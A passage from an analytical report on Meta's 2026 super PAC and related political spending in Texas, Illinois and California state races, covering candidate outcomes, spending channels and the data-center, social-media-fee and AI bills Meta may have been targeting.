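Ashby had the hardest of the three Senate contests, against Rhonda Ward, a hardline conservative running for the first time. Ward received nearly $2 million from one businessman, James Moyer, about ten times what Meta spent on Ashby. Ashby still won by 25 points. Cook beat two opponents and Ligon beat one, both by more than 40 points.

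Meta does not seem to have taken sides in the Texas Republican Party's factional disputes. Ashby was the more moderate candidate in the District 3 race, while Cook had run for speaker of the Texas House in 2025 as the candidate of the party's insurgent wing. Cook lost to Dustin Burrows, whom most Democrats supported.

All eight of Meta's House candidates were incumbents, and together they received only about $215,000. They would probably have won their primaries without the money. In 2026, 74 Republican members of the Texas House sought renomination and 72 got it. At least five of Meta's eight had primary opponents, and each of those five won at least 66% of the vote.

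Spending was low in all these races, at about $1.30 to $2 per vote cast in the three Senate primaries and those five House primaries. That would pay for a few pieces of mail and some online advertising per household, but not for the weeks of saturation advertising that a large super PAC can afford in a small district. Lee (2026), in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers*, reports that Tiffany Muller, who runs End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with Democrats, thinks even modest outside spending can be very effective in legislative races in small media markets such as rural Texas. Ashby's East Texas district fits that description, though Meta's $194,000 probably doesn't fully explain a 25-point margin.

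Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, also put money into these primaries. He gave $500,000 to the Texas Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republican candidates for the state Senate. Lee found that the fund spent $50,000 on each of two candidates, a third of what Meta spent on Ligon. It spent another $373,000 on advertisements, polling and other costs without specifying which candidates, if any, the money was for.

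### Texas after March

Lee counted ten of Meta's 11 legislative candidates as nominated and the eleventh, Ligon, as facing a special election in May, but Ligon had also won the March primary. Brandon Creighton had resigned from the District 4 seat to become chancellor of the Texas Tech University System, so the district needed an election on 2 May for the rest of his term and another in November for the next full term. Ligon won the May election against a Democrat, Ron Angeletti, with 75% of about 35,000 votes.

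Meta is not known to have spent anything on that special election, since the anonymous tracker logged no spending by Meta's Republican or Democratic super PAC in the months after the primaries. Any help Meta gave its Texas candidates in the autumn would appear in later filings.

Democrats took the Texas House in November for the first time in more than two decades, and voters removed Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, according to *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026). *Texas election results* (Evans, 2026) reported that Republicans kept the Senate.

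The three Senate candidates Meta backed all won, but by much smaller margins than Donald Trump had in the same districts in 2024. Cook won by 12 points in a district Trump had carried by 28. Ashby's margin was 14 points smaller than Trump's, and Ligon's was 18 points smaller. Ligon's margin over Angeletti fell from 50 points in May to 17 in November, when ten times as many people voted.

In Cook's race, Rena Schroeder, who had finished third in the Republican primary, endorsed the Democrat, Amy Martinez-Salas, because of concerns about support for AI data centers. Schroeder had won only 9% of the primary vote, so her endorsement probably moved few voters, but it shows that some Republicans also objected to AI data centers.

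Of the eight House candidates, the four in districts that Trump won by at least 36 points (Hefner, Harris, Kerwin and Curry) all kept their seats. Of the four in districts he won by 6 to 11 points (Meyer, Hull, Harris Davila and Lopez), only Meyer did.

Meta's Texas House candidates did about as well as one would expect without its support. Republicans held 14 Texas House districts that Trump had won by less than 12 points, and Democrats took 11 of them. Meta's candidates lost three of their four districts in this group, about the same rate. AI did not obviously decide the results either. In Harris Davila's district, for example, Democrat Chris Jimenez campaigned mainly on Harris Davila's votes for private-school vouchers and for a ban on THC, the psychoactive compound in cannabis.

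Meta could have foreseen some of these losses. In January 2026, before Meta had spent anything in Texas, the Democrats' national committee for legislative races named Lopez's district as one of its five Republican-held targets. It added the districts of Meyer, Hull and Harris Davila in June. The three incumbents who lost had received the three smallest sums on Meta's list, about $53,000 in total, or 4% of the Texas money. The Texas campaign looks designed for the primary, since Meta would have spent more on these candidates, and spent it later, if it had mainly wanted to protect friendly Republicans in November.

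The Meta-backed candidates who won will have less power than they would have had a year earlier. The five House members, four of them from safe seats, will be in the minority when the legislature meets in 2027. The three senators, Ashby, Cook and Ligon, belong to a 19–12 Republican majority, but a Democrat, Vikki Goodwin, will preside over the chamber as lieutenant governor. Much of the lieutenant governor's control over which bills reach a vote comes from Senate rules, which Republican senators can change by majority vote. If they do, the three senators may matter more to Meta than the five House members.

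### The Illinois primary

| Candidate | Office sought | Incumbent or open seat | Meta's spending by 13 March | Sports-betting spending in the race | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick | House, District 12 | Open | $230,000 | None | Won |
| Adam Braun | House, District 13 | Open | $172,000 | $468,000 | Lost |
| Aja Kearney | House, District 34 | Open | About $85,000 (estimate) | $291,000 | Lost |
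| Jaime Andrade | House, District 40 | Incumbent | About $74,000 (estimate) | $364,000 | Lost |

IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, a review of outside spending by Illinois public radio stations, put Meta's spending on the four candidates at about $750,000. Meta gave that amount to Making Our Tomorrow in February, but the committee probably spent about $100,000 less. State data republished by Follow the Money IL show spending of $561,032 by 9 March, and by late July the known total was a little over $650,000.

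The amounts for Kendrick and Braun come from Rich Miller, who runs the Illinois political newsletter Capitol Fax. In *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races*, Miller (2026) also put the committee's total on 13 March at $561,000, which leaves $159,000 for Kearney and Andrade together.

An earlier count allows an estimate of how Kearney and Andrade shared it. *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* divided the committee's first $340,000 into $142,000 for Kendrick, $106,000 for Braun, $49,000 for Kearney and $43,000 for Andrade. Kendrick's and Braun's shares hardly changed between the two counts. If Kearney and Andrade also kept their proportions, they had received about $85,000 and $74,000 by 13 March. The committee later spent roughly $90,000 more, which would raise some or all of the four figures.

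Kendrick won a crowded primary in District 12, in Chicago, and was almost certain to win in November because the city is Democratic and Democrats were gaining seats that year even in Texas. Andrade, the only incumbent of the four, lost to a challenger from the party's left.

By 13 March, independent expenditures in Illinois's state races, including the primary for state comptroller, had reached $5.5 million for the year. Two years earlier, the total for legislative primaries was a little over $500,000. Meta's committee accounted for about a tenth of the $5.5 million. American Future, a committee funded by the sports-betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, accounted for almost half. The two companies want lower taxes on betting and want to stop cities from adding their own.

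American Future spent heavily on the three Meta-backed candidates who lost. Braun had been DraftKings' lobbyist in the state capitol, and American Future spent $468,000 to support Braun and attack a rival, James O'Brien. Andrade had a third large backer, Common Ground Collective, a committee fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks. It spent $346,000 on the race, partly to criticize Andrade's challenger, Miguel Alvelo Rivera, for not voting in a couple of elections. As of 13 March, Meta had supplied roughly 27% of the money these three committees spent on Braun's behalf, 23% for Kearney and 9% for Andrade.

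It is therefore impossible to isolate the effect of Meta's money in three of the four races. Meta had pledged to run only positive advertising, while American Future was still sending negative mail in the last week. A voter in Braun's district who disliked the attacks on O'Brien may have held them against Braun, regardless of Meta's mail.

American Future backed ten candidates, and seven won. The three who lost were the only ones that Meta also supported. Meta's one other candidate, Kendrick, won a race that American Future did not enter.

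One possible explanation is that support from two unpopular industries gave opponents an easy target. In a press release, the campaign of Demi Palecek, who ran against Braun, attacked Braun's support from gambling interests and from the "MAGA billionaire" Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from “MAGA billionaire” Zuckerberg*. An association with MAGA, President Trump's slogan, is damaging in a Democratic primary in Chicago. But because of Braun's former job, opponents could have raised the gambling issue even without Meta's involvement.

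The choice of races could also explain the overlap. Several of American Future's winners, such as Kam Buckner and Aaron Ortiz, were sitting legislators with the usual advantages of incumbency. Braun, by contrast, had well-funded rivals for an open seat, and Andrade faced a challenger strong enough to worry three committees. Three defeats are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

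### Incumbents and open seats

Meta has said that it prefers to support incumbents and candidates for open seats, and none of the 16 candidates it backed in the two states was challenging a sitting officeholder. Other groups were just as cautious. By the weekend before the Illinois primary, Miller had not seen any of the independent committees there attack an incumbent.

Within that rule, Meta treated incumbents and open seats very differently.

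| Type of candidate | Number | Meta's spending | Won the primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent legislators | 9 | About $290,000 | 8 |
| Open legislative seats | 6 | About $1 million | 4 |
| Comptroller (Hancock) | 1 | $495,000 | 0 |

More than half of the candidates were incumbents, but they received only about a sixth of the $1.8 million in these figures. On average, Meta spent about $32,000 per incumbent and $168,000 per candidate for an open legislative seat. This split makes sense for a group that wants to affect who wins, since advertising has more effect in races for open seats.

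The small sums for incumbents are harder to explain as an attempt to win elections. Hefner and Harris each received $38,000 and won their primaries by about 50 points. These payments look more like access-oriented giving, in which a company supports people who will hold office anyway so that they will listen to it later. A few mailings may also have seemed an inexpensive precaution, because both incumbents had primary opponents, and in districts as Republican as theirs the primary is the only election an incumbent is at all likely to lose.

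Twelve of the 16 candidates Meta's super PACs backed won their primaries, but the four who lost had received about 46% of the money. Without Hancock, who lost the comptroller's race, the share spent on losing candidates falls to about a quarter.

Andrade's defeat shows a risk in backing incumbents. A company that supports a sitting legislator usually ends up with a grateful one, but if the legislator loses, the new member has won despite the company's advertising. Meta now faces this in six districts: the three Illinois seats where its candidates lost in March and the three Texas House seats that Democrats took in November. Meta did not attack the winners, which may limit their resentment.

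That restraint may not last. Miller wrote that some people wondered whether the 2026 primaries were only a test, after which companies as large as Meta and DraftKings would start spending against incumbents. Legislators generally hate having any primary opponent, and Miller thought the prospect of one backed by a company's money could frighten them. Legislators could take that threat into account even if Meta never carried it out.

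## Spending and results in California and other states

META California spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, who became the Democratic nominee for governor. Meta also supplied about half the money for a separate committee, California Leads, which spent about $3.7 million on three candidates for the state Assembly, the lower house of the legislature. Becerra and at least two of the three advanced from the primary on 2 June 2026. There is much less evidence about spending in other states, and none of it identifies any candidates.

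### Three channels that are easy to confuse

Of the three kinds of Meta money in California, only META California's $20 million belongs to one of the four super PACs and counts toward the $65 million. Press accounts often combine all three.

| Channel | Who paid | Amount | Known recipients or beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | Meta | $20 million, of which $3 million later went back | Becerra; a campaign for a housing bond |
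| California Leads | Meta and Google, $5 million each, and the venture capital firm SV Angel | Just over $10 million | Assembly candidates |
| Direct gifts in 2025 | Meta | $150,000 to the party and at most $118,000 to legislators | California Democratic Party; 20 sitting legislators of both parties |

These amounts come from *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), an analysis by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, published in Piedmont Exedra. It found that Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 California committees in 2025, nearly all of it to META California and California Leads.

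According to state records, the California Leads money did not pass through the super PAC. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces California's campaign finance law, publishes the largest donors to big campaign committees, and often the donors behind those donors. The FPPC's *Top Contributor Lists* (2026) name "Meta Platforms Inc." and Google as the sources of California Leads' money. When the super PAC is the donor, the lists give its full name, "Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California". Meta's $5 million for California Leads is therefore in addition to the $65 million.

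### What the top-two primary changes

California's primary sends the top two candidates to November regardless of party, so nobody can win the seat in June, however large the lead. The runner-up may lose momentum but stays in the race, whereas the runner-up in an Illinois party primary is eliminated.

The main danger of the system for a party is that its voters will split among too many candidates and leave it with none in November. Democrats feared this in the governor's race, where Fortune (2026) counted more than 50 candidates on the June ballot and two Republicans taking both places would have shut Democrats out in a state they dominate. That did not happen, and Abridged's *Five takeaways from California’s election, from Congress to the governor’s race* suggests either that Democratic voters acted strategically to prevent it or that it was never very likely.

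By late May, a Democrat would probably advance from the June primary, but it was unclear which one. A state Democratic Party poll reported by The American Prospect (2026) put Hilton, a Republican endorsed by President Trump, at 22%, Becerra at 21% and Tom Steyer, a Democrat and climate activist, at 15%. The next Republican, Chad Bianco, had 10%. Almost any Democrat would be the favorite against Hilton in November, so the June contest between Becerra and Steyer was likely to decide who became governor.

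In Orange County's Assembly District 67, one Democrat and one Republican advanced from the June primary, which settled the contest between the leading Democrats, Mark Pulido and Ada Briceño. In neighboring District 68, two Democrats, David Penaloza and Jessie Lopez, advanced and faced each other again in November. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) found that by mid-October, outside groups were concentrating on races between two Democrats in safe districts and on districts either party could win.

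| Candidate | Office | Channel | Amount | June primary | November opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier Becerra (D) | Governor | META California | $1.2 million to $1.7 million | Advanced, about 28% | Steve Hilton (R) |
| Mark Pulido (D) | Assembly, District 67 | California Leads | About $1.25 million | Advanced | Paulo Morales (R) |
| David Penaloza (D) | Assembly, District 68 | California Leads | About $820,000 | Advanced | Jessie Lopez (D) |
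| Andrae Gonzales (D) | Assembly, Bakersfield area | California Leads | About $1.66 million | Probably advanced | Not named |

This table lists opponents rather than final results because the news accounts behind it all predate the November vote. Becerra was in the strongest position of the four. In *California's GOP on Cusp of a Nominee* (Gomez, 2026), the political scientist Christian Grose expected Becerra to beat Hilton unless there was "a massive scandal or something really unusual".

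### The money for Becerra

Meta's money for Becerra arrived in two payments shortly before the primary. Steyer for Governor's *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs* put the first at $950,000 and said that, within hours of paying it, Meta had told 8,000 employees they were losing their jobs. A later release, Steyer for Governor's *Steyer Highlights Special Interests Buying Becerra and Keeping Costs High*, added a second payment of $245,000.

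The rival campaign's figures match press reports, though the campaign is not a neutral source. The San Francisco Standard's *Why Chevron and PG&E are spending millions to boost Becerra* (2026) also gave $950,000 for the first payment. The two payments total $1,195,000, which matches the $1.2 million that the New York Times attributed to META California in October. Both came before 2 June, so they are probably part of the $4.3 million that META California had spent by late July.

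According to the Standard, the $950,000 went to a pro-Becerra committee that also took $500,000 from McDonald's. That committee was almost certainly Working Families for Healthy Communities, whose official sponsors are labor and community health organizations. It spent $17.2 million on Becerra, according to CalMatters' voter guide. The next largest pro-Becerra group spent $1.8 million, too little to account for the corporate gifts the Standard describes. Much of what Meta paid for therefore probably reached voters under a name that sounds like a union project's.

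Meta's total is uncertain because the same voter guide also lists $478,572 that META California spent on Becerra in its own name. If both of Meta's May payments went to the Working Families committee, this sum is additional and the total is nearly $1.7 million. If the $245,000 paid for META California's own advertising, it is part of the $478,572 and the total is about $1.4 million. The Times figure of $1.2 million would be right only if the two payments included the entire $478,572, which is hard to reconcile with a single gift of $950,000 to another committee. The true figure is probably higher than $1.2 million, unless the $478,572 includes money that META California passed to others.

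Meta was a minor backer of Becerra by any of these counts. Outside groups had spent about $21.5 million supporting him by the end of October, and Meta's share was between 6% and 8%. According to Steyer's video, special interests had spent $53 million against Steyer, including $13.5 million from the utility PG&E and $10 million from the California Association of Realtors. Becerra would very likely have had a well-funded outside campaign without Meta.

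Meta also joined late, when Becerra was already ahead of Steyer in the poll. Other technology donors had taken a bigger risk earlier on Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026) reports that Mahan had more than $13 million in direct contributions and $21 million in outside support, and got less than 4% of the vote. Spending $1.2 million on the leading Democrat was cautious by comparison. It looks like an attempt both to oppose Steyer, who had a plan to tax AI companies, and to be on good terms with the likely next governor.

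### What else META California paid for

META California was created to elect candidates, but its second-largest traceable payment went to a ballot measure. It gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond to pay for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the FPPC lists. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to the same committee, and Airbnb gave $1 million. No committee opposing the measure raised enough money to appear in the lists. Such a contribution does little to elect lawmakers, though it may please the state politicians and builders who wanted the bond.

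Even if META California had made all its payments for Becerra and Proposition 1 by late July, and the higher total for Becerra is correct, about $2 million of the $4.3 million went elsewhere. Some of it may have helped candidates for the legislature, whom the committee was founded to support. The committee may also have spent money on consultants and polling or transferred it to other committees.

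The FPPC lists are a poor place to look for such candidates because they cover only committees formed mainly to support or oppose a particular candidate or measure. The California Secretary of State's *Voter Information Guide* (2026) explains that a committee must report its ten largest contributors once it raises $1 million. If META California bought $200,000 of mail for an Assembly candidate directly, the purchase and the candidate's name would appear in its itemized reports to the Secretary of State, not in the FPPC lists.

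### California Leads and the Assembly

California Leads had more than $9.5 million in the bank at the end of 2025, so it saved nearly everything for the election year. Firstenberg, who writes for the Phoenix Project, a group critical of technology money in Bay Area politics, reports how much it spent on Pulido, Penaloza and Gonzales. These payments must have been independent expenditures, because they exceed the $5,900 that an individual may give a legislative candidate per election (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*). Firstenberg calls them "donations" and says that most of the committee's money went into "candidate coffers", which cannot be literally true.

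The three sums total about $3.7 million. Meta supplied about half of the committee's money, so its share is almost $1.9 million, more than it is likely to have spent on Becerra. Spending per resident was also much higher. An Assembly district has about 494,000 people, so the $1.25 million for Pulido was about $2.50 per resident, compared with 3 cents per California resident for Meta's $1.2 million for Becerra.

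California Leads spent about as much on Pulido alone as Meta's Republican arm spent on all 12 of its candidates in Texas. But California races were so expensive that California Leads was still not the dominant group. In a 2026 CalMatters opinion article, *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature*, the campaigner Crystal Zermeño put independent spending in District 67 at $10 million, more than three times the amount when the seat was last open. About 98% of that spending favored Pulido over Briceño, a former hotel worker who had led a union local.

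The largest spender that Zermeño names in that race was Grow California, a committee founded by the cryptocurrency investors Chris Larsen and Tim Draper. It spent $2.6 million for Pulido and $1.5 million against Briceño. Airbnb spent $1.2 million, about the same as California Leads. Meta's half of the California Leads money was therefore about 6% of the outside spending in the district. Outside spending favored Pulido so heavily that it may well have decided the race, but Pulido's side would still have had about 11 times as much as Briceño's if all of Meta's money had gone to Briceño.

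The money in District 68 was more evenly divided. One union-funded committee raised almost $2.5 million for Lopez, a Santa Ana councilwoman. A business committee raised $1.1 million for Penaloza, including $100,000 from California Leads, and Grow California spent another $1.1 million on advertisements against Lopez. California Leads' other spending brought the total for Penaloza's side to about $3 million.

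Firstenberg writes that Lopez "lost by less than 1,000 votes", which probably means she finished behind Penaloza in June, since the FPPC lists both as qualified for the November ballot. Firstenberg also reports that 11 of the 12 legislative candidates backed by California Leads and Grow California won their primaries, but "winning" a top-two primary can mean coming second, which is an easier test than Meta's candidates faced in Texas and Illinois. Part of the credit for that record also belongs to Grow California, which Meta is not known to have funded.

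Meta's money also reached Assembly races through another group. The FPPC names Meta Platforms as one of the top donors to the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee. That committee gave $75,000 to the business committee for Penaloza and $100,000 to South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers, which supported Sara Deen in District 66. Meta may have had no say in either contribution, but a voter who saw an advertisement from South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers would have had to look up its donors' donors to find the connection to Meta.

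Technology companies and their founders gave at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups in the legislative races, according to Johnson and Kimelman. The two put total spending on Assembly and Senate races at more than $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. That is about $1.3 million for each of the 100 seats on the ballot, so even META California's full $20 million could have dominated only a limited number of races.

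### The direct gifts

Meta gave far less in direct contributions. About a month after it funded META California in the summer of 2025, the company gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 legislators from both parties. These gifts totaled at most $268,000, a little over 1% of what Meta put into the super PAC.

All 20 were incumbents, and the next primary was about ten months away. Giving that early, in amounts too small to be decisive, fits an effort to gain access to legislators much better than an attempt to change who holds office. The gift to the party also fits that explanation, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature.

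California officials may also ask companies to make donations to charities and other nonprofits, known as behested payments. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom and legislators of both parties. That was more than four times as much as its gifts to the party and legislators. Such payments give a company an obvious way to earn goodwill, though Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that they "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making".

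### Other states after March

The New York Times reported in October that Meta's committees had backed Democrats and Republicans in primaries, particularly in states considering AI bills or moratoriums on data centers. Anastasakos's summary mentions no state except California. The description could refer only to the states already known, since Texas legislators were debating data centers and California's legislature had considered more than 50 AI bills since December 2024. It does not establish whether Meta entered a fourth state.

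The Republican arm cannot have spent much outside Texas in the first half of the year. Its known spending in Texas left at most around $100,000 by July for other states and overheads combined.

Much less is certain about the umbrella committee and the Democratic arm, Making Our Tomorrow, which could have spent up to $2.1 million outside Illinois. The umbrella committee could have spent far more, even after the refunds, either directly or through committees in other states.

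An anonymous tracker logged no spending by either party arm in the months after the primaries, but it uses filings only from Texas and Illinois. It would have missed an advertisement that Making Our Tomorrow bought for a legislative candidate in New York, for example. Only the filings in each state could show whom Meta supported there.

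## What statements, advertisements and pending bills show about Meta's aims

Meta describes its super PACs as a response to state AI laws. But in Texas and Illinois, where its partisan super PACs spent their money, the proposals most likely to cost Meta money concerned data centers and social media, and its best-documented election advertisement was about taxes and schools. Meta seems to have been protecting its whole business, and different parts of that business were at stake in different states.

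| State | Proposal | Part of Meta's business affected |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Repeal of the sales-tax exemption for data centers | Data centers |
| Texas | Conditions on data centers' water use, noise and power supply | Data centers |
| Illinois | Monthly fee based on a company's number of users in the state | Social media |
| Illinois | Two-year moratorium on data center incentives | Data centers |
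| Illinois | Limits on algorithms for minors | Social media |
| California | SB 53, on safety disclosures by AI developers | AI models |
| California | SB 243 and AB 1064, on companion chatbots | AI chatbots |
| California | AB 1043, on age information from app stores | Social media and AI apps |

### What Meta said it wanted

When Meta launched the umbrella committee in September 2025, Brian Rice, the company's vice president of public policy, warned of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened innovation and investment in AI. Brian Baker, the Republican consultant who led the committee, called for state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries", in a statement carried by Quartz. Neither man named a bill or a kind of rule that Meta wanted to stop.

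Rice was only slightly more specific about California. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, quotes Rice as saying that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" and put the state's technology leadership at risk. Texas Scorecard noted that Meta published no legislative priorities alongside its spending in Texas.

Besides AI progress, Meta gave the umbrella committee the purpose of promoting parents' oversight of what their children do online. That purpose has much more to do with Instagram than with conflicting AI laws.

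Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, doubts that Meta and other AI companies want consistency. He told Lee that their goal is "to oppose any regulation, any limitation that they see", because laws are hard to reverse. Meta replied that it wants to avoid a patchwork, and pointed to Rice's earlier promise to support candidates who "embrace AI development".

Steinhauser's doubt is reasonable, because electing friendly legislators in Texas can only lead to fewer or weaker laws there, not make Texas law match California's. A company that mainly wanted uniform rules would do better to lobby Congress or promote the same bill in every state. But rules would also be uniform if no state regulated AI, so Meta's stated aim and the one Steinhauser suspects could lead it to back the same candidates.

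Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United argues more broadly that this kind of money can in effect buy favorable treatment and discourage officeholders from opposing the donor. Meta says on its political activity page that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return" and that it supports candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests". The two statements are compatible, since a company can help politicians who already agree with it without making a deal with them.

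The page also says that executives' personal political preferences do not influence the company's contributions. That is harder to believe of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through its share structure. Rick Hasen, an election law scholar at UCLA, told Nguyen that the super PAC is essentially a way for Zuckerberg to spend the company's money on "his political choices".

### What voters heard

Forge the Future Project released its first digital advertisements in Texas on 20 February 2026, three days after early voting began. According to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary*, the advertisement for Kelly Hancock praised efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, and mentioned neither AI nor data centers. Taxes are a natural subject in a race for comptroller, but the advertisement did not mention the office's role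 in data center tax exemptions.

There is less evidence about the advertisements for Illinois Democrats. Olander's *Illinois Democrats are trying desperately to tie their opponents to ICE* reports that Making Our Tomorrow had spent more than $22,000 on digital advertisements and mail for Jaime Andrade, but it does not describe their content. Andrade's own campaign paid for the mailer that caused an outcry in the race, so that mailer is not evidence of Meta's methods. It linked his challenger, Miguel Alvelo Rivera, to the expansion of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, because a congresswoman who endorsed Alvelo Rivera had received contributions from two colleagues who voted for a measure that included ICE funding, though she had opposed the measure herself.

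Leading the Future, the rival AI network active in congressional races, offers a fuller comparison because its committees advertised to both parties. In Texas it promoted Chris Gober to Republicans as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, only technology investment that would "defeat China". In Illinois the network told Democrats that Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman, had challenged Wall Street banks. The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?* called this subterfuge, since Bean had once been nicknamed "Wall Street's favorite Democrat". In both states the network appealed to voters with their own party's themes, as did Meta's Hancock advertisement and probably its Illinois mail.

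Campaign consultants pick whatever subjects win votes, and AI was a poor choice in 2026. A Quinnipiac poll that March found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. The choice of subject therefore does not prove that Meta had something to hide, but it does mean that a candidate who won with Meta's help cannot claim that voters endorsed Meta's views on AI.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, thinks the advertisements are really meant for politicians. Haworth told Nguyen that legislators fear a technology company will spend enormous sums "to help your opponent win", not that it will run pro-Facebook advertisements in their districts. If so, the content of the advertisements hardly matters. Meta's committees are not known to have attacked anyone in the Texas and Illinois primaries, which counts somewhat against this account, though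 a threat can work without being carried out.

Meta did argue for data centers under its own name, but to a different audience. The New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026) reported that the company had spent more than $6 million on television advertisements in Washington and state capitals with the message that data centers create jobs. One showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, while a narrator described the benefits to the local economy. The campaign cost about as much as Meta's four committees are known to have spent on elections by late July. Its placement suggests that Meta wanted to reach legislators and their staff as well as the public.

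### Data center rules in Texas

Meta has a lot at stake in Texas, where it plans a $10 billion data center near El Paso. The sales-tax exemption for data centers cost the state $14.6 million in 2014–15 and will cost an estimated $3.3 billion in 2028–29, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). Meta's share is not public, but even 1% of the 2028–29 estimate would be $33 million, more than the $1.23 million that Forge the Future Project spent before the primary.

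When Meta spent that money in February 2026, there was no pending bill to oppose, because the Texas legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years. At the start of April, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick told three Senate committees to study data centers, as FOX 7 Austin's *Patrick directs committees to examine data center growth and THC impacts* (2026) reported. In June, Governor Greg Abbott asked legislators to repeal the tax exemption, make data centers pay for their own grid connections and require cooling systems that reuse water. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Abbott did not propose giving counties more power over new projects, although counties across the state were complaining that they could not regulate them.

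On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit that paused projects waiting to connect to the grid, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development*. President Trump called the pause a mistake, but Meta endorsed Abbott's standards a week later. Meta (2026) supported the governor's review and said it already paid the full cost of its data centers' energy and water. Its statement did not mention the tax exemption. OpenAI, Amazon and Google also agreed to the standards, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Meta gives Texas data center standards a thumbs up* (2026).

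Meta's endorsement doesn't fit the claim that it opposes all regulation, but it may have been a practical choice. Rules that Meta says it already follows would cost it little, while Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who went on to defeat Abbott, wanted something worse for Meta, a moratorium on new approvals.

At least three of the Republicans Meta helped have since supported limits on data centers. Helen Kerwin, a state representative, wrote to Abbott asking for an "immediate pause" on large projects and called for a special session on the subject, according to New Project Media's *Texas lawmakers exploring data center legislation options amidst rising opposition*. Kerwin also set up a task force with two counties in her district, and both counties passed resolutions against further development.

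The other two, David Cook and Brett Ligon, are among the 15 joint authors of Senate Bill 338, which Senator Charles Perry filed in November. The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026) lists the bill's main terms. New data centers would need closed-loop cooling, an equally efficient system or an alternative source such as seawater. (Conventional evaporative cooling uses about 3.8 times as much water as a closed loop.) Operators would have to report their water use each year, and state regulators could set standards for noise and light. Companies that didn't comply could lose their grid connection or local property tax breaks.

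Meta can probably accept such a bill, since Perry said that many operators already do what it requires, and Meta had praised similar proposals from Abbott. Another joint author, Joan Huffman, has filed a bill that threatens the companies' finances more directly. It would repeal the tax exemption, whose cost to the state she calls "unsustainable", according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026).

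Kerwin's position is harder to reconcile with the idea that Meta chose candidates to protect its data centers, since a pause would stop all new projects. She may have changed her mind after February as local opposition grew. Or Meta may not have examined her views closely, because it spent at most $30,000 on her and she was a safe incumbent whose goodwill could help it on other issues.

### The Illinois fee

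On 18 February 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed a more direct charge on Meta's main business, a monthly fee on social media companies based on how many active users in the state they collect data from. Larger companies would pay more, and no company could pass the cost on to users. Bloomberg Law's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026) put the expected revenue at about $200 million a year, for education, and named Facebook and Instagram among the platforms that might have to pay. If Meta paid only a tenth of that, it would pay $20 million a year, about 27 times what it gave Making Our Tomorrow.

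The timing looks suspicious because the committee made its first recorded payment on the day of Pritzker's speech, according to Follow the Money IL. But the committee had registered in Illinois on 11 February and received Meta's money the next day, so the announcement cannot have prompted either step. Meta's lobbyists may have known that a fee was coming, or Meta may have already planned to enter the Illinois primary and the fee gave it another reason.

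*Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* lists two other measures before the legislature: restrictions on algorithms for minors and a two-year moratorium on data center incentives. Algorithms determine what people see on Instagram and Facebook, so restricting them would affect how the products work and possibly how long teenagers use them. None of the three measures is mainly about AI as Meta's launch statements use the term. The candidates' records do little to show which measure mattered most, because only Andrade had served in the legislature.

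### AI and child-safety bills in California

California's bills most closely match Meta's stated concerns. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and follow them. Meta announced its California committee in late August 2025, when the bill was near final passage. Leading the Future announced its plans the same day. Legislators were finishing their session, and Governor Gavin Newsom would soon have to sign or veto the bills they passed. Haworth told Nguyen that the announcements were "designed for maximum intimidation". Rice answered that Meta would back candidates of either party who recognized California's role in AI.

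The timing fits Haworth's account, but it also fits an ordinary campaign schedule, since the next primary was nine months away and a new committee needs time to organize. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September.

Other bills dealt with both AI and children. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Newsom signed it in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many such chatbots away from minors. Meta offers AI characters on its social networks, so such rules affect both its AI products and its social media business. This makes it difficult to say which of the two Meta was defending in California.

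### Age checks by app stores

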